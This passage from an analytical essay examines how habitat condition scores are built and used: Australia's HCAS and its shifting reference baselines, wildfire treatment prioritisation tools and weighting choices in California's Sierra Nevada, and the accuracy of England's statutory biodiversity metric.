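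CSIRO's researchers choose the reference sites mostly by applying rules to maps. For version 2.3, Williams and colleagues started with protected areas and surviving native vegetation. They then removed cropland, roads, mines, towns and most grazed or logged land, along with a strip one cell wide around every remaining patch. About 35% of the continent qualified. Local experts added and removed sites in two pilot regions, one in Queensland and one in Western Australia.

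Without local information about past land use, the researchers assumed that all recent additions to the reserve system were in reference condition. A former cattle station that had recently become a reserve could therefore be used as a standard for healthy habitat.

In heavily cleared regions, there may be no intact site to use as a reference, so field ecologists use the least damaged one they can find, known as "best on offer". In guidance for its field method, BioCondition, the Queensland Government calls such places reference sites. A site can also be a good reference for some features but not others. In its advice on water monitoring, the government notes that a pristine stretch of river is no guide to natural fish life if a dam downstream keeps the fish out.

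Williams and colleagues divided Australia into 7,296 units by region and original vegetation, and 1,815 of them, a quarter, had no reference site. HCAS fills these gaps with sites from other environments and adjusts for the expected difference. The researchers warn that substituting modified land for missing reference sites can shift the baseline, so this is better than treating the best local remnant as intact. But the adjustment is based on places that survive. If farmers cleared all the woodland on deep soil and left it on stony hills, any estimate of what the deep-soil woodland looked like is a guess.

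Even the best surviving sites are not pristine. Tom Harwood, one of the system's developers, told the University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute that millennia of human influence have left very few truly pristine places, if any.

### Thirty species out of 40, or out of 60

Suppose a patch of woodland has 30 native plant species. The best surviving woodland nearby has 40, but old surveys show that such woodland once had 60. The patch scores 30/40 = 0.75 against the present-day reference and 30/60 = 0.5 against the historical one. HCAS scores depend on the reference in the same way, although HCAS does not count plant species.

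Suppose a fund pays to restore any site that scores below 0.6. The patch would qualify under the historical reference but not under the present-day one.

A depleted baseline can also help a project get funded. Suppose another fund pays for projects that raise a site's score by at least 0.2, and a project would bring back 10 species. The score would rise by 0.25 against the present-day reference but only 0.17 against the historical one, so the project qualifies only under the depleted baseline. Afterwards, the patch has 40 species and a perfect score, so no later project there can raise the score or qualify for funding, although 20 species are still missing.

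Comparisons between regions also become misleading. An identical patch would score 0.5 in a region where intact woodland with 60 species survives, compared with 0.75 in the depleted region. The first fund would send money only to the region that has kept its woodland.

### How the latest version differs

Version 1.0 was a trial with one-kilometre cells. It took its reference sites from nature reserves and gave them all a score of 1. Version 2.3 used 250-metre cells and images from 2001 to 2018. It no longer gave every reference site a 1, and it used studies of how many native species survive under different land uses to set the average score for natural areas.

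*HCAS 3.3 (1988-2024) base model estimate of habitat condition (90m grid)* (Valavi, Levick and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version. Its cells are 90 metres wide, so nearly eight fit in one old cell. It uses 14 satellite measures instead of seven, covers 37 years instead of 18, and compares cells with a pool of about 590,000 reference sites instead of 200,000.

It also gives a margin of error for each cell. Valavi and colleagues ran the model more than 100 times on different random samples of the reference sites and recorded how much each score varied. This shows where a score depends heavily on which sites were sampled, but it cannot reveal a loss that all the sites share. If every surviving woodland lacks the same 20 species, every sample will lack them too, and a score may be too high even though its margin of error is narrow.

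### How well the scores match other evidence

Williams and colleagues checked version 2.3 against two sets of expert judgements. Nine ecologists used Google Earth images to score points along 11 lines across Australia, and 21 experts scored 314 sites they knew. The r² value, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.69 for the first set and 0.67 for the second. When they compared the earlier version 2.1 with about 17,000 field observations from four states, r² was only 0.17.

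The low figure is partly due to the states measuring condition in different ways. But the high figure from Google Earth may overstate how well HCAS performs, since the ecologists also looked at the land from above and could not see under the trees. HCAS does best at broad distinctions. It agreed with an older national map on 87% of the land when both used two classes, natural and intensively modified, and on 42% when both used five.

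In a separate check of the reference sites, Williams and colleagues found that plots where nearly all the plant species were native were much more likely to lie in a reference site than plots where half were. This is reassuring about weeds but is little help in detecting missing species, because a woodland that has lost 20 of its 60 native plant species and gained no weeds is still 100% native.

CSIRO acknowledges in the official record for the latest map, *Habitat Condition Assessment System (HCAS) version 3.3 90m gridded habitat condition long-term* (2025), that no field programme exists to validate HCAS and that there is no "truth" to test it against. It adds that the final rescaling changes the cells' scores but not their ranking. Errors in the rescaling could therefore change which sites receive money if a fund pays for every site below 0.6, but not if it pays for the worst 1,000 sites.

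Experts' baselines can shift as well. *The Habitat Condition Assessment Tool* (Munroe, Giljohann and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current rules for scoring sites, under which a score of 1 means the integrity a site might have had before European colonisation. Experts begin with the best and worst sites they know but do not have to score them 1 and 0, so the best site they know could score 0.7.

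Each expert also scores a few of the same photographs as other experts, so the researchers can correct for people who are unusually generous or strict. This corrects only for differences between experts. If they have all spent their careers in the same depleted woodlands, they may agree with one another and all be too generous.

### Which decisions use the scores

Most published government uses of HCAS are in reports, including the 2021 national State of the Environment report and ecosystem accounts for the Murray–Darling Basin. These accounts record the extent and condition of nature much as financial accounts record assets. The environment department has also used HCAS to set benchmarks for its own performance. Williams and colleagues mention unpublished work on species and places that federal law protects, but don't describe any decision that followed from it.

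HCAS could influence restoration funding through the Nature Repair Market, a voluntary scheme set up under a 2023 law. *The Ecological Knowledge System (EKS) for the Nature Repair Market* (Murphy, Ferrier and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan to forecast each project's benefit from the expected improvement in condition, the links the project would create between habitats, and the importance of the ecosystem. HCAS would help supply the condition scores, and buyers could use the forecasts to compare projects.

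Murphy and colleagues define a score of 1 as the condition of the land before 1750, but HCAS compares land with the most intact places of the satellite era. The definition and the measurement match only if those places still resemble their state in 1750, and in some respects they don't. Australia has lost more than 30 native mammal species since colonisation, including several that dug over the soil, and a reserve can look much the same from space after losing them.

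### Five other ways to set the baseline

The choice of reference can give the woodland patch almost any score from 0.5 upwards. The species numbers here are invented.

| Reference | Species | Score of a site with 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Before industrialisation | 60 | 0.50 |
| What the future climate could support | 48 | 0.63 |
| Best surviving site | 40 | 0.75 |
| The site itself on a recent legal date | 32 | 0.94 |
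| The site as a new ecosystem | 30 | 1.00 |

A pre-industrial reference date keeps old losses in the accounts, so a region gains no advantage from having cleared its land early. The usual criticism is that nobody surveyed most of the land at the time. In *Rapidly quantifying reference conditions in modified landscapes*, Gibbons, Briggs and colleagues took a practical middle course. They used 462 sites of native vegetation in south-eastern Australia and defined the reference as vegetation with relatively little sign of human modification since European settlement. This definition is historical, but the evidence comes from surviving sites.

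The baseline can be a recent legal date. Such a date is enforceable because satellite images can show who cleared what after it. Harvey Locke and other supporters of a "nature-positive" goal want the world to stop and reverse losses measured from 2020. Critics object that choosing a recent date excuses all earlier losses. Brazil's 2012 Forest Code, for example, exempted many small properties from restoring forest cleared before July 2008. Soares-Filho and colleagues calculated in 2014 that the new code as a whole cut the area owners had to restore by 58%, from about 50 million to 21 million hectares.

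**Land under Indigenous management.** Munroe and colleagues avoid the problem that the Noongar people's fires pose for a baseline without people by telling experts to treat Indigenous burning as part of an ecosystem's natural pattern. They state that integrity "does not require an absence of people". The historian Bill Gammage has argued that Aboriginal people shaped vegetation across the whole continent with fire, but others think he overstates their influence. In 2011 Mooney and colleagues found no clear change in the charcoal record when people first arrived, although later pollen studies in the south-east suggest that shrubs spread after colonisation disrupted burning. The effect of Indigenous fire probably varied from place to place, so a national rule would need local knowledge. HCAS has the same weakness as the 2019 tree map, because both learn from reserves where managers may have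 stopped the burning.

**A baseline that moves with the climate.** SER Australasia, the regional body for restoration ecologists, expects climate change to make local ecosystems change faster. If 12 of the 60 species can no longer survive in the area, a planner who insists on all 60 will waste money on plants that die. But lowering the reference to 48 raises the patch's score from 0.5 to 0.63 even though no species have returned, and the accounts no longer show the loss caused by climate change. Reporting both scores would avoid this, because planners could use the moving one to guide planting and the fixed one to record loss. Murphy and colleagues left climate futures for later development. The baseline for the annual HCAS scores already moves a little, because HCAS compares each year's image of a cell with the same year's images of its reference sites. A drought that browns both, or a lasting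 decline that affects both, may therefore leave the score unchanged.

Richard Hobbs and other ecologists argue that some places have changed too much to go back, and that managers should value these "novel ecosystems" for what they now provide. In Puerto Rico, for example, forests of the introduced African tulip tree have grown on abandoned farms and shelter native seedlings. Carolina Murcia and colleagues replied in 2014 that nobody had shown how to tell when change is irreversible, and that people could use the idea as an excuse to give up on restoration. This objection is especially serious when a score determines payments, because a landowner could avoid the cost of restoration by letting a site decline until it qualified as new. Under SER Australasia's standards, much depends on how strong the case for irreversibility is. Where damage is permanent, the standards recommend restoring as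 much function as practicable and staying as close as possible to the original ecosystem.

### What recent data leave out and old records can restore

A model trained on recent data learns what the surviving examples look like. It is trained to predict those examples accurately, so if the best surviving sites have 40 species and it predicts 40, there is no error to correct. More data from the same period will make it more confident in that prediction. The latest version of HCAS reaches back to 1988 instead of 2001, which helps account for recent clearing, but 1988 is still two centuries after colonisation.

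Historical records can supply what is missing. Old plant surveys, museum specimens, surveyors' notes, photographs and pollen in lake mud can show that a species once grew somewhere or that a plain used to have large trees. They don't have to replace the satellite model. If records show how much a reference site has lost, a planner can correct the score:

$$\text{historical score}=\text{present-day score}\times\frac{\text{what the reference site has now}}{\text{what it once had}}$$

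For the woodland patch, this gives 0.75 × 40/60 = 0.5. The correction is easy to apply to a species count but harder to apply to HCAS, whose score combines several features of the vegetation. Even so, roughly estimating that the best local site deserves 0.7 would be better than assuming it deserves 1.

Historical records are limited. Williams and colleagues checked their reference sites against a national collection of plant surveys that goes back to 1900, but they kept only the latest survey of each plot, and 99% of those date from 1970 or later. They suggest using each plot's full survey history in future, which could reveal species that disappeared between visits. Most older accounts come from settlers who recorded what was useful to them, such as timber and pasture, and ignored small plants and insects. Experts can also draw opposite conclusions from the same records, as they have about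 the historical density of California's forests.

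## Forest thinning and burning in the Sierra Nevada

In the conifer forests of California's Sierra Nevada, restoration planners more often look for places with too many trees than for places that have lost trees or species, which are the usual targets elsewhere. The US Forest Service's *Fire and Fuels* describes fire as the dominant force that shaped most of these forests. For much of the twentieth century the authorities put out nearly every fire, loggers took many of the largest trees, and small trees filled the gaps. When such a forest burns now, the fire can reach the treetops and kill almost everything.

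Managers try to prevent this by thinning (cutting mostly the smaller trees) and by deliberately setting mild fires. California aims to treat a million acres (about 400,000 hectares) a year, and Franklin and Greenspan (2026) report in *Tracking Headwaters Management for Wildfire Resilience in California* that it is over halfway to that goal. Crews can't reach all the dense forest soon, so someone has to decide where they go first.

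### ForSys, Planscape and Vibrant Planet

The Forest Service had many maps of fuel, fire risk and watershed health, but according to Oregon State University's *Scenario Planning*, it had no tool for turning them into priorities. ForSys, an optimizer that does not learn from data, serves that purpose. The user gives each planning unit a priority, and ForSys groups high-priority units into projects large enough to be worth sending a crew to. It then ranks the projects within constraints such as a budget.

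Planscape is a free website that runs ForSys on public maps of California. The California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force, which helped build it, says users choose actions based on their own preferences and compare the results with other people's. The Task Force's *Planscape Adds Free Tool to Model the Impact of Wildfire Resilience Treatments* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Planscape's makers added 20-year projections of what each set of treatments would do.

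The Vibrant Planet Platform is a commercial product that also uses ForSys. Safford, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *A collaborative, cloud-based decision support system for structured wildfire risk mitigation planning*, describe how it works:

1. A machine-learning model, trained on laser surveys, estimates the height and cover of the trees from aerial photographs.
2. The platform divides the forest into units of about 3–4 hectares with similar trees and terrain.
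3. For each thing people value, such as a power line or an owl's habitat, a "response function" gives the effect of a fire or a treatment as a number from −1 to 1. Experts or simulations supply these numbers.
4. Users assign weights to eight objectives, which include safety, water, recreation and biodiversity.
5. The platform picks the treatment with the highest weighted score for each unit, and ForSys groups the units into projects.

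Users therefore set priorities mainly in step 4, though they also help decide in step 3 what goes on the list. Suppose thinning a unit scores +0.6 for safety and −0.3 for biodiversity. The thinning is worthwhile if the two have equal weight, but not if biodiversity has more than twice the weight of safety. If users leave biodiversity off the list, the platform can't take it into account when choosing projects.

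The northwest office of the Bureau of Indian Affairs used the platform's risk estimates to set budgets for fuel reduction, and a California fire district used the platform for a community protection plan. In Colorado, more than 40 organisations agreed on 39 things to protect and chose about 240,000 hectares to treat. The platform predicts that treating this land, 29% of the area, would reduce the wildfire hazard across the whole landscape by 42%.

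That figure is a forecast, and the platform doesn't yet simulate how treatment changes the chance that a place burns. When foresters checked its recommendations, they agreed with it on about 85% of the feasible treatments but often on fewer than half of the best ones. Everyone who wrote the paper has worked for the company, and they call for independent tests.

### From map layers to condition scores

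A planner can't add tonnes of carbon to trees per hectare. Povak, Manley and Wilson (2024), in *Quantitative methods for integrating climate adaptation strategies into spatial decision support models*, put every map on a common scale from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable):

$$s=2\,\frac{x-x_1}{x_2-x_1}-1$$

Here $x$ is the measured value, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the cut-offs for the worst score (−1) and the best score (+1). Values beyond a cut-off get the same score as the cut-off. If the cut-offs for carbon are 20 and 220 tonnes per hectare, a forest with 170 tonnes per hectare scores 0.5.

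The cut-offs can come from published research, expert opinion or the data. For one carbon measure, Povak and colleagues scored the lowest tenth of small watersheds −1 and the highest tenth +1. This makes the present landscape the baseline, so the scores would stay the same if every watershed lost half its carbon. Australia's habitat maps carry the same risk of a shifting baseline.

The straight line is a value choice too, because it makes each extra tonne of carbon equally valuable until the score reaches its limit. Someone who mainly wanted to restore bare land would use a curve that rises steeply at first. Someone who thought very dense forests were a fire hazard would use one that rises and then falls. Povak and colleagues allow for such curves, but the user has to choose one.

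The next step is to decide what to score. Manley, Povak and Wilson (2025), in *TPOR*, present a framework of ten "pillars": forest resilience, fire dynamics, carbon, biodiversity, wetlands, water, air quality, fire-adapted communities, the economy, and social and cultural wellbeing. Each pillar has two or more elements, and users choose the metrics for each element. The framework came from a 2018 workshop with more than 30 people from universities, the Forest Service, state agencies, two conservation organisations and a forestry association. The published list of institutions includes no tribe or residents' group.

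The scoring doesn't use machine learning, but some of its input maps were made with it. For example, the tree map that Povak and colleagues used came from statistical models trained on field plots and satellite images.

### The weights hidden in an equal average

*Going slow to go fast* (Manley et al., 2025) used the framework to compare two objectives on 978,000 hectares around Lake Tahoe, about 840,000 of them forest. The Forest Service researchers had data for five of the ten pillars, with 21 metrics. The other five, including air quality, therefore had zero weight, so smoke from deliberate burning did not count against a plan.

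To get one resilience score, the researchers averaged the metrics in each element, then the elements in each pillar, and finally the five pillars. This method weights the metrics unequally, so a metric that shares its pillar with many others has little effect on the score.

| Pillar | Metrics | Share of the total score for each metric |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Carbon in living trees | 20% |
| Fire-adapted communities | Chance of mild fire near buildings | 20% |
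| Fire dynamics | Two on severe fire, one on area disturbed by fire | 5% or 10% |
| Biodiversity | Spotted owl habitat, two species counts, five functional groups | 1.3–6.7% |
| Forest resilience | Eight, including tree density, large trees and time between disturbances | 1.7% or 3.3% |

Carbon has 12 times the weight of tree density, although nobody seems to have argued that it should. Suppose thinning raises a stand's tree-density score from −0.8 to +1, lowers its carbon score by 0.2, and changes nothing else. The total changes by 1.8/60 − 0.2/5 = −0.01, so the thinning looks slightly harmful. If all 21 metrics had equal weight, the total would change by (1.8 − 0.2)/21 = +0.08, and the thinning would look worthwhile. Real thinning affects more than two metrics, but the example shows that splitting a pillar into more metrics can reverse a decision.

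Two of the five equal pillars concern fire, so fire makes up 40% of the total. The main metrics of these two pillars overlap. Across the landscape, the chance of severe fire and the chance of mild fire have a correlation of −0.76, so places with a low chance of severe fire usually have a high chance of mild fire and do well on both metrics. If a planner merged the two into a single fire pillar, leaving four equal pillars, fire's share would fall to 25%.

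### Two plans for the same forest

The first objective was to reduce the near-term danger of severe fire. A place counted as favourable if it had more than a 75% chance of burning at low intensity. The researchers divided the land into 382 areas that firefighters use for planning, bounded by features such as roads and ridges. They had ForSys select places to treat until 50% of each area was favourable, and then continue until 75% was.

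The second objective was long-term resilience. A place counted as favourable if its resilience score was above 0.25, and ForSys had to reach the same two thresholds, 50% and 75% favourable land, in each of 119 watersheds. Land that was already favourable counted towards both. The 50% threshold is based on earlier simulations, which suggest that treating about half a landscape changes how fire moves through it. The 75% threshold represents a landscape that is mostly in good condition.

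Both plans put land around buildings and power lines first, but their priorities after that were nearly opposite. The fire plan next prioritised land in poor condition that was likely to stay that way as the climate warmed. The resilience plan left such land until last and favoured old forests, places rich in species or carbon, and sites where treatment could improve several pillars at once.

| | Before | Fire plan, 50% | Resilience plan, 50% | Fire plan, 75% | Resilience plan, 75% |
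|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hectares treated | | 150,407 | 327,157 | 330,857 | 491,449 |
| Land around buildings treated | | 46% | 68% | 61% | 73% |
| Mild-fire score | −0.35 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Resilience score | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Carbon score | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Biodiversity score | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.04 |

At the 75% threshold, the fire plan improved the mild-fire score 83% more per treated hectare than the resilience plan did. The resilience plan improved the resilience score 50% more per treated hectare than the fire plan did. The resilience plan needed more land largely because only 4.7% of the forest met its standard at the start, while 28.6% met the fire plan's.

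That 28.6% includes lakes, bare rock and land that had burned in the previous ten years, such as parts of the 2014 King Fire, which killed nearly all the trees across a large area. Such land is unlikely to burn severely because it has little left to burn. It would get the highest score under an objective that counts only the chance of mild fire, which shows the risk of relying on a proxy.

### Who and what gained

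The researchers conclude that the fire plan mainly benefited communities near the forest, while the resilience plan did more for forest health, carbon and wildlife. But the mild-fire score is an average over the whole landscape, and land around buildings makes up only 3.9% of the forest. The resilience plan treated more of that land at both thresholds, and the researchers assumed that treatment there would fully achieve mild fire under either plan. The fire plan's higher score at the 75% threshold therefore mostly reflects forest farther from buildings. Milder fire there may still protect towns, since fires travel, but the study did not simulate fires spreading towards them.

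The results for carbon and wildlife also depend on assumptions, because the researchers assigned the effects of treatment by rule instead of simulating or measuring them. Under the fire plan, crews thinned any forest with more than 40% canopy cover down to 25–40%, which lowered the scores for carbon and for many species. Under the resilience plan, they thinned less and only where cover exceeded 60%, and the carbon score did not change. The study therefore assumed, rather than found, that resilience treatments would not lower the carbon score. The researchers call their results indicative, not predictive.

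The comparison also held future conditions fixed, so it didn't count trees that would survive under either plan because a later wildfire burned less fiercely. That omission probably lowers the fire plan's carbon score most. The two plans also differed in their planning areas and in how heavily crews thinned, and the resilience plan's larger areas gave ForSys more freedom. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the objective.

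At the 50% threshold, the plans shared 63,838 hectares, or 15.4% of all the land that either selected. The researchers take this small overlap as a sign that the objectives can complement each other. But two plans of these sizes placed at random in the forest would share about 59,000 hectares, so the overlap may be small only because the plans were still fairly small.

At 75%, the plans shared 252,326 hectares. This overlap is 44.3% on the same basis as the 15.4%, and about 30% larger than chance would produce. The paper's figure of 30.8% is lower because the shared land is counted twice in the total. On this shared land, managers would have to choose between heavy thinning for fire and lighter thinning for old forest and wildlife. Where the plans do not overlap, the main conflict is over money and crews.

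### Was the old forest open or dense?

Several of the metrics depend on what the forest was like before fire suppression, which researchers have debated since the 1990s. In 2021 Keala Hagmann, Paul Hessburg and colleagues reviewed more than a century of research on dry western forests. They concluded that frequent fires of low and moderate severity had kept many of these forests more open and patchy than they are today. William Baker, Chad Hanson and colleagues replied in 2023 that the review had left out a large body of evidence. They argued that the old forests varied widely and included many dense stands, and that severe fire was a normal part of them.

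In the nineteenth century, federal surveyors divided the West into squares and recorded the trees nearest the corners. Baker used these records in 2014 to reconstruct Sierra forests, and found many dense stands, as well as signs of past severe fire over roughly a third of the area. Levine and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on six stands where researchers had mapped every tree. Its estimates were 1.2 to 3.8 times the true density. Baker and Mark Williams replied that Levine's team had misapplied the method, which Levine's team denied.

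**Timber inventories.** Around 1911, Forest Service crews counted trees along strips of Sierra forest and found far fewer per hectare than grow there now. Baker and Hanson argued in 2017 that the crews had undercounted, partly because they estimated by eye. Hagmann and colleagues responded that Baker and Hanson had misread the records and that their corrections were unjustified.

A tree that survives a fire may keep a scar, which researchers can date from the tree's rings. At many Sierra sites, the scars show a fire every 10 to 20 years. Baker objects that this counts any fire that scarred a few of the sampled trees, however small the fire was. If a fire comes every 10 years but burns a quarter of the site each time, an average spot burns only once in 40 years. But in 2010, Farris and colleagues compared scars with maps of known fires in an Arizona park and found that careful sampling gave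 a good estimate of how often an average spot burned.

Baker and Hanson's side also cites early photographs, newspaper reports and the ages of trees in modern survey plots. Critics say an average age can hide a few very old trees that survived many fires. The test on mapped stands is the most direct evidence in the dispute, and it weakens the case that forests were generally dense. But it doesn't show that severe fire was rare everywhere, and both sides accept that some occurred.

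How a program scores a stand depends on how dense the planner believes healthy stands were. Suppose a planner believes that healthy stands had at most 150 trees per hectare and gives −1 to any stand with 450 or more. A stand with 300 trees per hectare scores 0, and thinning it would raise the score. If the planner instead believes that healthy stands often had 300 trees per hectare, the same stand scores +1 and thinning it would not raise the score.

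Fire frequency has a similar effect. One metric in *Going slow to go fast* compares recent disturbance with historical fire frequency, and treatment brought it to +1 everywhere. A place that has gone 48 years without fire has missed four fires if fires historically came every 12 years, but only one if they came every 40. The metrics for severe fire score higher when burned patches are smaller, whereas Hanson values severely burned patches as habitat for species like the black-backed woodpecker, which feeds on insects in dead trees.

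The resilience score's treatment of carbon is a problem even for those who accept the open-forest view. Povak and colleagues cite studies suggesting that Sierra forests held much less carbon when fires burned regularly, yet the scoring gives the highest marks to the forests with the most carbon today. Because the benchmark is the past for fire but the present maximum for carbon, a forest that returned to its historical state would lose points on one of the score's most heavily weighted metrics.

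The dispute matters less for land next to houses, because whether flames will reach a roof depends on the fuel there now rather than on what the forest was like in 1850.

### Resist, accept or direct

Even if people agree on a historical baseline, it may be impossible to restore in a warmer climate. Under the Resist–Accept–Direct framework, managers can try to prevent a change, let it happen, or steer it towards a new state they prefer. If a severe fire turns a pine forest into shrubland, for example, they can replant pines, leave the shrubs, or plant oaks that tolerate more heat.

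Povak and colleagues built a model called PROMOTE to map where such choices arise. It gives each place one score for its present condition and another for its condition over the next 40 years, using a simulation of tree growth, fire, insects and drought.

| Strategy | Condition now | Expected condition |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Good | Good |
| Protect | Good | Poor |
| Adapt | Poor | Good |
| Transform | Poor | Poor |

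Each strategy is a corner of a square, and a place gets more support for a strategy the closer it lies to that corner. With $D$ for the distance to the corner, the support is:

$$S=1-\frac{2D}{2.8284}$$

The number 2.8284 is the length of the square's diagonal. A place that scores −0.6 now and 0.4 in the future has support of 0.49 for Adapt, −0.03 for Transform, −0.21 for Monitor and −0.50 for Protect. When Povak and colleagues applied the model to carbon, they found no clear best strategy for most of the landscape. Support was strong (above 0.5) for Monitor on 12.1% of the forest, Transform on 10.7%, Protect on 7.6% and Adapt on 0.6%.

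Protect corresponds to resisting change, but Transform leaves open whether to accept the change or direct it. The model's output doesn't settle that question or whether to spend money on such land. At the 50% threshold in the 2025 study, the fire plan treated 52% of Transform land and the resilience plan treated 9%. The fire plan's choice makes sense if the aim is to stop severe fires soon, and the resilience plan's if the aim is to invest where a good forest is likely to last.

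The 2025 study deliberately used a near-worst-case forecast for these labels. The forecast comes from a single climate model and assumes very high emissions and little forest management. With a milder forecast, some land could move from Transform to Adapt, which would give it a better chance of treatment under the resilience plan.

### Objections to setting priorities this way

Some critics object to thinning itself. Hanson directs the John Muir Project of the Earth Island Institute, which sued in 2022 to stop tree removal in Yosemite National Park. In 2023 a federal appeals court declined to halt the work while the case continued. The lawsuit concerned environmental review, not a planning program, but a plan from ForSys or Planscape would face the same objection if it called for thinning in old forest.

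Planners also rank places for thinning and burning. A panel of 19 scientists advised California on this in 2021, and its members rated the importance of 13 factors in a survey reported in *Prioritizing Forest Health Investments* (Tubbesing, Martinez and Smith, 2021). Treatment design ranked first, local fire hazard second, wildlife habitat fifth and environmental justice eighth. These rankings are expert judgements, and another panel might rank the factors differently.

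The panel also warned against choosing projects mainly because they are ready to start, because places with staff and finished plans would keep getting the money while places with greater needs but no staff waited. The panel found that the state's usual index of disadvantaged communities works poorly in rural areas, so adding that index to a program as a map layer would not make a plan fair. It cautioned against applying its advice to the chaparral shrublands of southern California, where clearing vegetation may do less to slow a fire and preventing ignitions may do more.

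*Going slow to go fast* also warns that if managers always choose the projects with the most benefit per dollar, they will treat flat land near roads first. Each later round will cost more for less benefit, until the remaining forest is too expensive to treat. A program that maximizes the return from this year's budget does not count that future cost unless someone adds it to the objective.

Climate and Community's *Water & Working Lands*, based on four years of research in the same region, warns that more funding alone doesn't guarantee the greatest benefit for nearby communities or forest restoration workers. The ten-pillar framework includes jobs and wellbeing, but the 2025 study had no data for those pillars. Two plans that differed only in whether they employed local crews or outside contractors would therefore have received the same score.

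## England's biodiversity metric and the use of one score for all habitats

In England a habitat score has legal force, unlike the planning score in California, which managers can overrule if they disagree with it. Under the Environment Act 2021, most developments that need planning permission must raise the habitat score by at least 10%, and developers must maintain the gain for at least 30 years. This policy, Biodiversity Net Gain, has covered most large developments since 12 February 2024 and small ones since 2 April 2024. Before construction starts, the local council must approve a plan showing where the gain will come from.

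The score comes from the statutory biodiversity metric, a fixed formula that involves no machine learning.

### From a field to a number of units

Duffus, Atkins and colleagues (2025), in *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity*, set out the formula for habitat that already exists:

$$\text{units}=\text{area}\times\text{distinctiveness}\times\text{condition}\times\text{strategic significance}$$

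| Part | What it stands for | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Size of the habitat | Hectares |
| Distinctiveness | Rarity and conservation value of the habitat type | 2 (low), 4 (medium), 6 (high), 8 (very high) |
| Condition | How close the habitat is to its best state | 1 (poor), 2 (moderate), 3 (good) |
| Strategic significance | Whether it serves local priorities for nature | 1, 1.1 or 1.15 |

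The government has set a distinctiveness score for each habitat type. An ecologist visits the site, identifies the habitats and judges their condition with a checklist. Hedgerows and watercourses have their own units, based on length.

One hectare of medium-distinctiveness grassland in moderate condition, with no strategic significance, scores 1 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 units. A developer who builds over it must provide 8.8 units. If the ecologist rates the grassland's condition one step lower, as poor, it scores 4 units and the developer must provide only half as much, 4.4 units.

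The formula has three more multipliers for new habitat, which reduce the score if the habitat is difficult to create, takes a long time to mature or lies far from the development. Suppose a developer plans a hectare of new grassland that would score 12 units in good condition before multipliers of 0.8 for difficulty, 0.7 for time and 1 for distance. The grassland counts as 6.7 units, so the developer needs about 1.3 hectares to cover a debt of 8.8 units. The developer can create it on the site or pay a landowner to do it elsewhere, and can buy credits from the government as a last resort.

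The multipliers determine how much each habitat counts relative to others. A hectare of the most distinctive habitat in good condition scores 24 units, as much as 12 hectares of the least distinctive grassland in poor condition. The rules block some exchanges of this kind. For example, developers who harm a lowland meadow must agree special compensation with the council.

The baseline is the site's condition shortly before development. If farmers ploughed up a flower-rich meadow 60 years ago, the site counts as cropland, and the developer has to improve on cropland's score by 10%.

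### Plants, insects and birds

The checklists mostly describe vegetation, so the score is a proxy for animals only if animals do well where the vegetation scores well. Duffus and colleagues tested this with pitfall traps, which are cups sunk into the ground to catch crawling animals. They trapped on 14 parcels of grassland and field margin around Oxfordshire in 2022 and another 22 in 2023, then compared the catches with each parcel's distinctiveness multiplied by its condition.

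The score was not significantly linked to the number of animals or species, either overall or for groups such as spiders and ground beetles. Seven nationally scarce species turned up about as often on low-scoring parcels as on high-scoring ones. The result closest to significance was in May 2023, when catches tended to be larger on high-scoring parcels, but chance alone would produce a pattern that strong about 6% of the time.

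Duffus and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect a weak link reliably. They argue that this matters less than it seems because councils use the metric one site at a time, so a step up in score should reflect a difference large enough to detect among even a few sites. Their argument is reasonable. A very distinctive grassland in good condition scores 12 times as much as a poor, ordinary one, and if invertebrates differed by anything like that much, a sample of 36 parcels should have been enough to detect it. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong link, at least for ground-dwelling animals in grassland and farmland.

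Marshall, Wade and colleagues (2024), in *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity*, covered more kinds of habitat. They scored 24 long-studied sites and compared the scores with existing records of plants, birds and butterflies, using measures such as the number of species, the number of threatened species, and how widespread or rare the species were. Higher scores went with better results on most of the plant measures but on none of the bird or butterfly measures.

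Even for plants, the link was modest. Each extra unit per hectare was associated with about 1% more plant species, so a site with the highest score in the study (24 units) would have roughly a quarter more species than one with the lowest (2). On the example hectare, a rise from 8 to 8.8 units would correspond to less than 1% more. Some link with plants is also expected because ecologists use plants to identify the habitat.

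The bird result is weaker evidence than the plant result. Only eight sites had bird records, and the researchers had to average the scores of all the plant plots within 500 metres of each bird survey route. Birds also range over many parcels, so a single field's score may be only weakly related to the birds found there, even if the metric is good. Marshall and colleagues expect a 10% gain in units to bring small benefits for plants and negligible ones for birds and butterflies, unless land managers also manage for particular species.

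### Gains that come from assessors' mistakes

Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues (2025), in *England's statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons in ensuring metrics for nature markets*, tested how much the score depends on who does the survey. In an online test, 155 ecologists used photographs and videos to assess four habitats, each shown at random in either good or poor condition. For grassland and woodland, they recognised poor condition much more reliably than good condition. Even when "moderate" also counted as correct, the chance of a correct assessment was only 53% for neutral grassland (a fairly flower-rich type) in good condition and 74% for modified grassland (mostly improved pasture) in good condition.

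The researchers then used the error rates from the test to simulate ecologists assessing 10,000 parcels of each habitat twice. When these two types of grassland stayed in good condition, the average parcel appeared to gain more than 10%. The average apparent gain was below 10% for the other two habitats, and for any habitat that stayed in poor condition.

Random mistakes produce an average gain because percentage changes are measured against the starting score. Suppose a grassland is always in good condition, but each assessor is equally likely to call it good, moderate or poor. A parcel recorded as poor and then good gains 200%, while one recorded as good and then poor loses only 67%. The average over all combinations of the two assessments is a gain of 22%.

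Adding up units instead of averaging percentages removes much of this gain, because the average score in the example is the same on both visits. A mistake in the first survey has a more lasting effect. If an ecologist records good grassland as moderate before construction, the developer owes a third fewer units.

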